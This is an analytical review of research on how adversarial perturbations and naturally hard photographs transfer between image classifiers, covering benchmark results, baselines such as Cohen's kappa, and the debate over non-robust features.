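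Perturbations transferred from transformers to ResNets about twice as often as in the other direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same asymmetry between ViT-B and the convolutional network Inception-v3 for every attack it compares. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) suggests this is because transformers rely less on fine, rapidly varying patterns in the image. A perturbation made only of such patterns would affect a convolutional network more than a transformer.

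A small perturbation that fools both a ViT and a BiT usually exists, but an attack that uses only one of the models often fails to find it. Mahmood and colleagues computed perturbations from the gradients of both models together, then gave each perturbed ImageNet photograph to one of the two at random. The chosen model was wrong 91.8% of the time, which implies that at least 83% of the perturbed photographs fooled both models.

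### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much attacks have improved at a perturbation limit of 16 levels. All the perturbations were crafted on a ResNet-50. The table gives the share of 1,000 perturbed images that each target model got wrong or, in the last column, assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Target model | Plain iterative attack | Strongest untargeted method | Strongest targeted method |
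|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 98.8% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 98.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 90.6% | 41.5% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 95.3% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 96.3% | 84.3% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks, and the benchmark groups the other four as vision transformers. With the plain attack, the difference between the groups is visible but not sharp, since Inception-v3 is fooled only slightly more often than Swin. The strongest untargeted method almost removes this difference. Such methods generally compute gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image, so that the perturbation depends less on how the source model responds to one exact arrangement of pixels.

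Targeted transfer has changed even more. In 2016, Liu and colleagues could make a second network predict the attacker's chosen class at most 4% of the time. The method in the last column, using a single source model, succeeds on 41.5% to 93.6% of images. It was designed for untargeted attacks, but it has the highest average targeted success rate in the benchmark.

Differences between model families are much clearer in an experiment with a stricter limit on perturbation size. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained a second network to produce perturbations of at most 10 levels that disrupt a single internal unit of a VGG-16, then tested them on 41 ImageNet models. On average, the perturbations changed the answers of 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images, but those of seven transformers on only 25.0%. The best earlier methods in their comparison reached 71.5% and 18.9%. When an attacker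 could try ten perturbations per image and needed only one to work, NAT's rates rose to 93.9% and 44.9%.

The difference between the two benchmarks can't be attributed to the limit of 10 rather than 16 levels alone, because they also differ in source model, method and choice of transformers. Nakka and Alahi also count any change of answer, including one from wrong to right. The results do show that a method can improve transfer among convolutional networks without closing the gap to transformers.

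*Defense That Attacks* adds an average over many pairs. It tested perturbations of up to 16 levels from four small source networks on eight larger targets, all with standard training. The targets still classified 32.9% of the images correctly, so they were wrong on about 67%. That includes mistakes they would have made anyway, because the 2,000 photographs were a random sample from ImageNet. Closely related pairs, such as two DenseNets or two vision transformers, again showed particularly strong transfer. MobileNetV3, which borrows parts of its design from the EfficientNet family, was vulnerable to perturbations from an EfficientNet, so shared components may matter more than a shared name. (Perturbations from robust source models transferred better still.)

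Most of the target models in these benchmarks are designs from 2021 or earlier. The results therefore measure how well new attacks work on older classifiers, not how well the same perturbations would work on recent models such as the Perception Encoder.

Wang and colleagues also note that published rates are often hard to compare. Many attacks looked good mainly because their designers had compared them with weak alternatives, and several newer attacks did worse than an older one under equal conditions. Some studies tested images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The choice of downloaded weights also matters, because newer versions of the standard ResNets were trained on more varied images and are harder to fool.

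### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that fools a model on a large share of all photographs. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that universal perturbations transferred to other models less often than perturbations made for individual images. They computed targeted perturbations of both kinds on a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad groups, such as birds, trucks and fungi. They then tested them on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, counting only images that had fooled the first model. The result held for all ten groups and on both of the other models.

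This is surprising because universal perturbations look more meaningful to people. When magnified, they show patches that resemble the target class, such as dogs' heads or the outlines of cars. They also keep some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas an image-specific perturbation has no more effect than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Evidently, something other than patterns people can recognize makes ordinary perturbations transfer.

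Park and colleagues then tested how much a new network could learn from each kind of perturbation. They added perturbations aimed at randomly chosen classes to photographs, labelled each photograph with its chosen class, and trained the network on the result, so only the perturbation linked a photograph to its label. On normal photographs, the network reached 74.5% accuracy after training with image-specific perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy fell as more images shared one perturbation, from 57.4% when the researchers computed each perturbation on eight images to 21.8% when they used 32.

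A universal perturbation thus contains less of what other networks can learn from photographs, which is consistent with its lower transfer rate. But a pattern that has to work on many images may also push each one less far past the source model's decision boundary. The experiments with κ suggest that this smaller push would lower transfer by itself, and counting only images that fooled the source does not correct for it.

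### Classifiers with hand-designed features

Neural networks learn their features from data, but older classifiers used features that people designed. One such method, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides a greyscale version of the image into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction. This summary is coarse, so it might filter out a faint perturbation. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* with perturbations from a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

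They report that single-step perturbations of at most 4 levels reduced the accuracy of HOG classifiers by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. AlexNet, a neural network that takes pixels directly as input, lost 14.4%. They conclude that hand-designed features offer no protection.

The larger drops are partly an effect of memorization. Hsain and colleagues perturbed the same photographs on which they had trained the classifiers, and some of these classifiers did far better on those photographs than on new ones. Their results for one HOG setting make this visible:

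| Classifier | New photographs | Training photographs | Perturbed, up to 4 levels | Perturbed, up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

At 4 levels, the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on perturbed training photographs than on new, unaltered ones. Any change that made the pictures less familiar might have lowered its accuracy as much, and the study did not test random noise. The linear support vector machine, which separates classes with straight boundaries, gives the best evidence because it had memorized almost nothing. It lost about a third of its accuracy at 4 levels and more than half at 8. At 8 levels, all four classifiers were also much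 less accurate on perturbed photographs than on new ones. So perturbations transfer to hand-designed features, though the size of the effect at 4 levels is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The study used only one source model and did not repeat its training runs.

The single-step attack did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of these four classifiers with eight HOG settings, although PGD was much stronger against the VGG-16 itself. Hsain and colleagues suspect that PGD's extra steps exploit complex features that the network computes and HOG does not, and that a single large step disturbs the edges that both kinds of classifier use.

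## Which kind transfers more when both are measured alike?

Among classifiers from roughly 2012 to 2021, natural hard images transferred more widely than perturbations from plain attacks, and differences in method probably can't explain the gap. Natural hard images don't clearly transfer more than perturbations from the strongest current attacks. Both conclusions come from comparing separate studies. No published experiment seems to have tested unaltered photographs and perturbations on the same pairs of models with the same baseline.

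The claim that natural hard images transfer more comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They contrasted ImageNet-A, which fooled every model family they tested, with adversarial perturbations, which they said mostly fool only models from the same family as the one they were made on. They took the statement about perturbations from Su and colleagues and did not check it by attacking their own models. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) says that researchers are still looking for consistent and fair ways to compare transfer even for perturbations alone.

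### Differences between the two measurements

Careful studies of adversarial perturbations count only images that the target model classified correctly before perturbation, so the perturbation must have caused any error. ImageNet-A photographs are unmodified, so they have no earlier version to check. The target may misclassify one for reasons unrelated to the source model's failure, and the error still counts toward the transfer rate.

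All 66 classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared misclassified the same 4.7% of ImageNet test images, nearly a fifth of the average model's mistakes. Perturbation studies often exclude such images by starting from photographs that every model labels correctly, which leaves an unusually easy set. Only 327 of 1,000 photographs met this standard for all 18 models in the study by Su and colleagues. Easy photographs probably need a larger perturbation to be misclassified, so this selection may lower the transfer rate of perturbations.

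The failures also differ in how much confidence the source models have in the true class. ImageNet-A includes a photograph only if that confidence is at most 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit to make the photographs resemble the results of untargeted attacks, which also leave little confidence in the true class. The comparison is fair for an attack that raises the loss as far as it can. But an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error can stop when the true class and its rival are tied, with up to 50% confidence each. Su and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change, transferred worst of the four they tried.

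The students picked the photographs by hand, which probably lowered the photographs' transfer rate. They kept clear pictures of a single object, which other models should classify more accurately than the blurred or cluttered ones the students rejected. Perturbation studies have no equivalent step and rely on a small ε to keep the picture recognizable.

The choice of attack matters even more. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest method fooled Inception-v3 more than five times as often as the plain attack at the same ε, and a larger ε raises the rate further. The nearest equivalent for photographs is how strictly they are filtered, and Hendrycks and colleagues used only one setting.

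Models also take images of different sizes. Resizing does little to a photograph, but Su and colleagues found that it can greatly reduce a perturbed image's effect on the target, so they cropped the image or added a white border instead. Resizing perturbed images will lower the measured transfer for a reason unrelated to what the two models learned.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose that two models each misclassify 240 of 1,000 photographs, and that 150 of their mistakes are on the same photographs. (The numbers are invented.)

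| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 670 | 90 |
| Model A wrong | 90 | 150 |

The transfer rate from A to B is 150 out of 240, or 62.5%. If B's mistakes were unrelated to A's, B would still misclassify 24% of the photographs that fool A. Transfer above chance is the difference between these rates, here 38.5 percentage points.

This difference depends on how accurate the target is. A model with an error rate of 24% can exceed chance by at most 76 points, and one with an error rate of 60% by at most 40. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that social scientists developed. It has nothing to do with the confidence setting κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack. It compares the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong with the share expected by chance:

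$$\text{Cohen's kappa} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$$

Here *p* with a subscript is each model's accuracy. In the example, the models agree in this sense on 820 of 1,000 photographs, so the observed share is 0.82. The expected share is 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.635. Cohen's kappa is then (0.82 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635), or about 0.51. A value of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, 1 means they fall on exactly the same images, and a negative value means the models tend to fail on different images.

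*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets Cohen's kappa for two equally accurate models by supposing that, on each photograph, one model either copies the other's result, right or wrong, or answers independently. Kappa is the probability that it copies. In the example, B copies A on 51% of photographs and errs at its usual rate of 24% on the rest. B therefore fails on 51% plus 24% of the remaining 49% of A's failures, which is the 62.5% above, allowing for rounding.

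Mania and colleagues' figures give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 for an average pair of the models they tested, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 pairs were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with 85% for the ImageNet pairs, but nearly all of that difference reflects the higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Networks from different architecture families can easily share failures that no attacker designed. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks on 160 photographs reduced to line drawings. The two networks whose errors agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, were DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in family, depth and wiring. Networks from the same family agreed more on average, but agreement was high between nearly all pairs. This high agreement was specific to networks. On another set of altered pictures, which combined the shape of one object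 with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and only 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50. So pictures that are hard for everyone can't explain most of the networks' agreement. These were altered images, though, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary photographs.

Cohen's kappa also has limits. Klein and colleagues found that its 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 images, so the 0.79 from 160 drawings is a rough figure. Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If one model is right on 80% of images and another on 70%, kappa can't exceed 0.74, even when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger one. If one model is always wrong, kappa is 0. The source models are wrong on every photograph in ImageNet-A, so their kappa would be 0 both with AlexNet, which the photographs nearly always fool, and with the latest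 models, which they seldom fool.

### A baseline for perturbations

Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, 990 of them fool the source model, and 300 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 30.3%. If the target labelled every original correctly, all 300 mistakes are new. But any disturbance of that size might have caused some of them, so the transfer rate should be compared with the error rate under random noise of equal size. The simplest way to match the size is to change each pixel value by as much as the perturbation did, up or down at random. If this noise makes the target misclassify 5% of the same images, the transfer above that baseline is about 25 percentage points.

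*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reports an experiment of this kind on handwritten digits. The researchers trained support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each network on 10,000 random MNIST images. They then tested the classifiers on random perturbations and on perturbations made using each kind of model. Perturbations from the neural networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random ones did, so the effect of random noise explains little of the transfer in that setting.

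Cohen's kappa is not a useful measure of transfer for the 1,000 perturbed images as they stand, because the source is wrong on all but 10 of them, so agreement with it carries almost no information. If the target is also wrong on 2 of those 10, kappa is about 0.003, even though nearly a third of the perturbations transfer.

A balanced set of images solves this problem for both kinds of failure. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images so that the reference model, here the source, is right on exactly half. Kappa then equals the copying probability whatever the target's accuracy. It also becomes a simple subtraction. Let *T* be the target's error rate on the images the source gets wrong, which is the transfer rate, and *B* its error rate on the images the source gets right. The two models agree on a share (*T* + 1 − *B*)/2 of the images and would agree on half by chance, so

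$$\text{Cohen's kappa} = T - B$$

For perturbations, the noisy copies can serve as the images that the source gets right, which gives 0.303 − 0.05, or about 0.25. For the two models with 240 mistakes each, *B* is 90 out of 760, or 11.8%, and the result is again 0.51. With these invented numbers, natural hard images transfer about twice as strongly as perturbations.

For ImageNet-A, one would calculate *B* from images that the filter rejected, such as the 72,488 dragonfly photographs that did not fool the source models. These come from the same website as the dragonfly photographs in ImageNet-A. A target's error rate on them would show how much of its failure on ImageNet-A occurs because photographs of that type are difficult in general.

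### Two studies that come close

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, examined both kinds of failure on the same models. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83% and ran PGD with 50 steps and a limit of 8 levels. For every pair, they counted only photographs that both models labelled correctly beforehand and averaged the error rates in the two directions. They report the natural logarithm of the percentage, which converts back as follows:

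| Models compared | Average score | Approximate transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different starting weights | 4.23 | 69% |
| ViT-S models with different starting weights | 4.21 | 67% |
| ResNet-50s with different training recipes | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S models with different training recipes | 3.44 | 31% |
| All 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

(An average of logarithms gives a figure at or below the ordinary average, so the true mean rates may be somewhat higher.)

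Hwang and colleagues also found that when perturbations transfer more between two models, those models tend to misclassify more of the same unaltered images. This correlation doesn't show whether natural hard images or perturbations transfer more, because it could be just as strong if shared mistakes on photographs were five times as common as shared mistakes on perturbed images.

A more direct comparison comes from Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, though it uses generated pictures instead of photographs. Their method starts from Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a text. While the picture forms, the method steers it towards a wrong class, using both the source model's gradients and a prompt that names the true class and the wrong one together. Collins and colleagues wanted to imitate natural hard images, which often contain features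 of the class that a model mistakes them for. They tested these pictures and ordinary PGD perturbations on the same source and target models. With a ResNet-50 as the source, the targets made these errors:

| Target model | Original photographs | PGD perturbations | Generated, gradients only | Generated, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 7.6% | 11.8% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 44.3% | 72.1% |
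| ViT-H | 10.9% | 10.5% | 29.7% | 45.3% |
| Swin-B | 4.5% | 5.5% | 38.4% | 65.2% |
| DeiT | 7.4% | 8.2% | 39.1% | 67.0% |

PGD fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.4% of images but raised the target models' error rates by at most about 4 percentage points. ViT-H misclassified about a tenth of the perturbed images, but its error rate was the same on the original photographs, so these errors are not evidence of transfer.

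Much of the generated pictures' large lead may have causes other than transfer. The fourth column is a better baseline for them than the error rate on the original photographs, because the program created the pictures from scratch. This column comes from an earlier method that uses the source's gradients without the double prompt, and its error rates change little with the source. Swin-B, for example, misclassified 38.4% of the pictures made with a ResNet-50 and 34.9% of those made with ViT-H. Targets therefore probably misclassify many pictures from this program whatever the source. The full method's error rates are between 16 and 28 points higher than those in this column.

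Some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. If the prompt asks for a burger and a banana, the picture may show both, yet a classifier that answers "banana" is marked wrong. For the results in the table, Collins and colleagues picked as the wrong class the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class, so the image generator may have drawn something between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem in ImageNet-A by leaving out classes that are easy to confuse.

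The generated pictures also don't closely resemble hard photographs. By Fréchet inception distance, those in the last column were about as far from ImageNet-A (95.9) as the original photographs were (94.7). When the method targeted a random wrong class, its pictures were closer to ImageNet-A (77.3) but transferred less. The PGD attack, run at default settings, was also weak, since Wang and colleagues got more transfer to Inception-v3 from a plain attack. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about photographs, but it shows how much of a published perturbation rate can come from mistakes the target model would have made anyway.

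### The published rates side by side

The table below lists natural hard images first, then perturbations. A baseline of 0% means that the study used only images the target model labelled correctly beforehand and did not subtract the effect of noise.

| Source model | Target model | Images counted | Transfer or error rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s | VGG-16 | Photographs that fooled both sources in all ten crops, then hand-picked (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 97% | At most about 10%, ordinary photographs of similar classes |
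| Two ResNet-50s | Largest Perception Encoder | The same photographs | 7% | 15%, ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes |
| Average of 66 models | Another of the 66 | Every test photograph the source misclassifies (Mania and colleagues) | About 69% | 24%, chance |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with other starting weights | Both right beforehand, limit of 8 levels (Hwang and colleagues) | About 69% | 0% |
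| Average of 69 models | Another of the 69 | Both right beforehand, limit of 8 levels (Hwang and colleagues) | About 15% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Both right beforehand, limit of about 16 levels (Mahmood and colleagues) | 24% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | All perturbed images, default PGD (Collins and colleagues) | 12% | 8%, original photographs |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | All perturbed images, strongest method, limit of 16 levels (Wang and colleagues) | 99% | Probably below 18%, the rate for the plain attack |
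| ResNet, VGG or DenseNet | Same family, different depth | Source right beforehand, limit of about 77 levels (Su and colleagues) | Nearly 100% | Not separated from the target's own mistakes |

The fairest comparison is between the two averages over many models, because neither uses a filter as severe as the one behind ImageNet-A. Among the 66 older models, when one model misclassified an ordinary photograph, another did too about 69% of the time, against 24% by chance. Among the 69 newer models, about 15% of plain perturbations transferred. Little of this gap comes from the 4.7% of photographs that all 66 older models misclassified. Without them, the rate for photographs falls only to about 62%, and the chance rate to 21%.

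The two averages come from different models, and bad labels raise the average for photographs. A limit of 16 levels would raise the average for perturbations, but these differences would have to be very large to reverse the order. It is therefore fairly certain that photographs transferred more than plain perturbations between older models of different families, though how much more is uncertain.

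The gap is smaller between two networks of the same design. About 69% of plain perturbations transferred from one ResNet-50 to another, while a newly trained ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of ImageNet-A. Changing the architecture removed most of the plain perturbations' effect and almost none of the photographs', which supports the part of the claim about families. But error rates near 100% can hide differences between families, and the photographs' rate was that high from the start because the filter had selected such thorough failures.

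The strongest attacks remove the photographs' advantage. They fool Inception-v3 about as often as ImageNet-A fools the convolutional networks of its time. They also fooled a ViT on 91% of images, whereas ImageNet-A fooled two DeiT transformers on 72% and 81%. Because the transformers differ, it is uncertain which kind of image transfers better to them, but with the strongest attacks, most perturbations now transfer from one model family to another.

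The main benchmarks tested perturbations mostly on older models, so there is little perturbation data to compare with the photographs' results on current models. The photographs were also selected using an older model, ResNet-50. Their low transfer rate today shows that ResNet-50's failures no longer carry over, but not how often photographs that fool one new model would fool others.

### A matched experiment

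An experiment could settle the question by drawing both kinds of image from one pool of photographs and using the same models throughout:

1. Collect new photographs and have people label them without help from any classifier. Discard those on which people disagree.
2. Choose models from several architecture families, all with the same input size, and let each serve as source and as target.
3. For each source, gather the photographs it misclassifies. Record by how much the logit of the wrong class exceeds that of the true class.
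4. Pair each of these with a photograph of the same class that the source labels correctly. Perturb the second photograph and stop when the wrong class has the same lead. Because both images go through the same source, it does not matter that logits have different ranges in different networks.
5. Add the controls: for the hard photographs, others of the same class that the source gets right; for the perturbed ones, copies with random noise of equal size that the source still gets right.
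6. Try all the images on every target, including those whose originals the target misclassifies, and calculate *T* − *B* for each kind.

With 1,000 failures and 1,000 controls per source, each *T* − *B* would have a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect gaps like those in the table. The experiment would need several attacks and values of ε, because the result could depend on which attack and ε were chosen. It should also report weak and strong failures separately, because an attack can easily make a model more confident in its mistake than most photographs do.

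If photographs still transferred more at equal confidence, the difference would come from the type of failure itself. If the gap disappeared, the high transfer rates on ImageNet-A would mostly reflect how its images were filtered. Using 2026 models as sources would also show whether other models still share their mistakes on photographs, which ImageNet-A can no longer measure.

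## Do perturbations transfer because models learn the same non-robust features?

Perturbations from standard attacks probably transfer in large part because models learn the same non-robust features. A network trained only on perturbed, wrongly labelled images learns to classify ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that are useful for ordinary photographs too. A new network doesn't learn this from perturbations built not to transfer. These experiments don't show whether separate models also share weaknesses unrelated to useful patterns.

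### Defining a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define features for a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or something no person would notice. A feature is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label *y* by at least ρ on average:

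$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if some agreement survives after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes, δ is one of them, and "inf" means the worst case over all of them. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

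Suppose the faint cat texture from the earlier example is a fixed pattern across an image's 3,072 pixel values. In cat images (labeled +1), some values are 2 levels higher than average and the rest are 2 levels lower. In dog images (labeled −1), the pattern is reversed. A program can measure how far each value departs from the average in the direction of the cat pattern, take the mean of all 3,072 departures and divide it by 2. The result is about +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Other differences between photographs might move each value by about 30 levels, but if they affect each value independently, they move the mean by only about half a level. The texture therefore predicts the label very well.

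An attacker who may change each value in a cat picture by 4 levels can shift them all against the texture pattern, which lowers the mean from +2 to −2 and the texture feature from +1 to −1. Suppose a second feature measures the animal's shape in the same way, but from differences of 50 levels. The same attacker can lower that feature only from +1 to +0.92. Shape is therefore robustly useful, while texture is useful but non-robust.

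A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class based on the sign of the total. If one classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 2, the cat scores 3 before the attack and about −1 after it, so the classifier labels it "dog". The same perturbation also fools a separately trained classifier that gives texture a weight of 1.5, because the score drops from 2.5 to about −0.5. A classifier that gives texture a weight of 0.5 still scores the cat at about 0.5 and labels it "cat". On this account, a perturbation transfers to the extent that the target model relies on the same brittle features as the source.

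### Training on relabelled images

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost nothing else could teach a network the right answer:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule. On CIFAR-10, the rule moves every class to the next one on the list, so birds become cats and cats become deer.
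3. Perturb the photograph with 100 steps of PGD so that the ResNet-50 gives the new class. The l2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 2.3 levels out of 255 per value.
4. Label the perturbed photograph with the new class. To a person, it still shows a bird, and the label "cat" looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
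6. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks reached these accuracies on ordinary test photographs:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
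| Perturbed photographs, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new classes by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chance accuracy is harder to state for Restricted ImageNet because 118 of its 203 classes are dogs, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the ResNet-50, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary photographs, because the quirks don't help tell real cats from real deer. The network did much better than that, so the perturbations contained something that real cats and deer also have.

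The fixed rule makes the test harder because the visible content of the training pictures is now consistently paired with the wrong label. Every picture labelled "cat", for example, shows a bird. A network can fit these pictures equally well by learning the shapes or the perturbations, but if it learns the shapes, it will call birds cats and be wrong on nearly every test photograph. To check which it had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network against the shifted labels, where calling a cat a deer counts as correct. It scored 16.2% on those and 43.7% on the true labels, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the shapes.

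When they computed the perturbations on a robust model instead, the result reversed, with the new network scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Small perturbations seldom change a robust model's answer, so they add little of the new class to the picture, and the network learned the shapes. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so the 43.7% came from what an ordinary model's perturbations contain.

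The experiment also answers an objection to the definitions. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. For example, one can add to the shape feature a term that is zero on every real photograph but enormous after a tiny change. The sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, though all its usefulness comes from shape. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such features. But if real networks relied on them, the perturbations would have changed only the useless term, and the new network would have linked shapes to the wrong classes. The definition is too loose, but the experimental finding is narrower and does not depend on it.

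Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, as a small model can learn from a large model's answers. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it cannot have copied the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it copied the features, that would fit their claim, because the new network could not have worked on real photographs unless those features were useful there.

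Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they picked another at random and changed its pixels until a robust model's internal features for the two images matched. A network trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way was 85.4% accurate on normal photographs. Under attack with the l2 limit of 0.5, it classified 21.9% correctly, compared with 0% for a network trained on the normal photographs and 70.9% for one with adversarial training. Changing only the data gave some resistance, but much less than adversarial training did.

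*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found a larger shortfall in 2026. With l-infinity perturbations of up to 8 levels, accuracy under attack was 2.0% for a network trained on such cleaned data and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the perturbations that fooled the first network at this limit also affected other networks trained on the cleaned data, which suggests the first network had found new brittle features in that data. A feature depends on both an image's content and how a network processes it, so it may not be possible to remove all non-robust features by editing a dataset.

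### The test on five architectures

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain useful patterns. To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images they had perturbed with the ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. For each architecture, they compared the resulting network's accuracy on ordinary photographs with how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images. This also held for targeted transfer.

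With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and two unrelated rankings of five items have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly. A close fit is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the strength of the relationship remains very uncertain.

A more serious problem is that all the perturbations came from one source model, a ResNet-50. An architecture that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does would probably both learn more from its perturbations and be fooled by them more easily. The non-robust feature hypothesis predicts this correlation, but a general resemblance between architectures could also produce it. Using each of the five architectures as a source would have given 20 pairs of different architectures, making it possible to check whether an architecture learns most from the sources whose perturbations fool it most.

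### Perturbations built not to transfer

In a reply to the paper in the online journal *Distill*, Nakkiran reasoned that when PGD moves a picture of a dog towards "airplane", it may make the picture slightly bluer. Blue is a real feature of airplane photographs, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. The rest of the perturbation may fool only the network it was made for, and Nakkiran looked for a way to use that part alone.

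His method needs the source model *f* and ten more ResNet-18s, trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs from different starting weights. For an image *x* with correct class *y* and chosen wrong class *t*, the attack lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term is small when the source model gives the wrong class, and the second when the ten other networks, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, still give the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a new ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, and scored the resulting network on both the true and the shifted labels:

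| Attack | Fools the source | Targeted transfer | Relabelled training: true labels | Relabelled training: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fool the source model almost every time but almost never fool the new ResNet-18. A network trained on the perturbed images also learns nothing from the perturbations that helps it classify ordinary photographs. Its accuracy is 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learned the visible shapes, which came with the wrong labels.

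Each side counted this result in its favour, which was possible because their claims are compatible. Nakkiran wanted to show that a network has many weaknesses that are "just bugs", with no basis in the data. He found one for nearly every image, at the same perturbation limit as ordinary PGD, so non-robust features cannot be the cause of all adversarial vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim they were. Their point was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful but brittle features would remain. They also saw the result as new evidence about transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer also did not teach models useful features. When they added Nakkiran's perturbations to their graph of five architectures, the new point fell on the trend line.

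That last observation is weaker evidence for shared useful features than it may seem, because Nakkiran's method removes anything the ten other networks respond to, whether or not it is useful for classifying photographs. If all ResNet-18s shared a blind spot unrelated to the data, the method would remove that too. Separating the two possibilities would require perturbations that transfer well but from which a model learns nothing useful for classifying photographs. If such perturbations were easy to make, shared useful features could not be the whole explanation of transfer.

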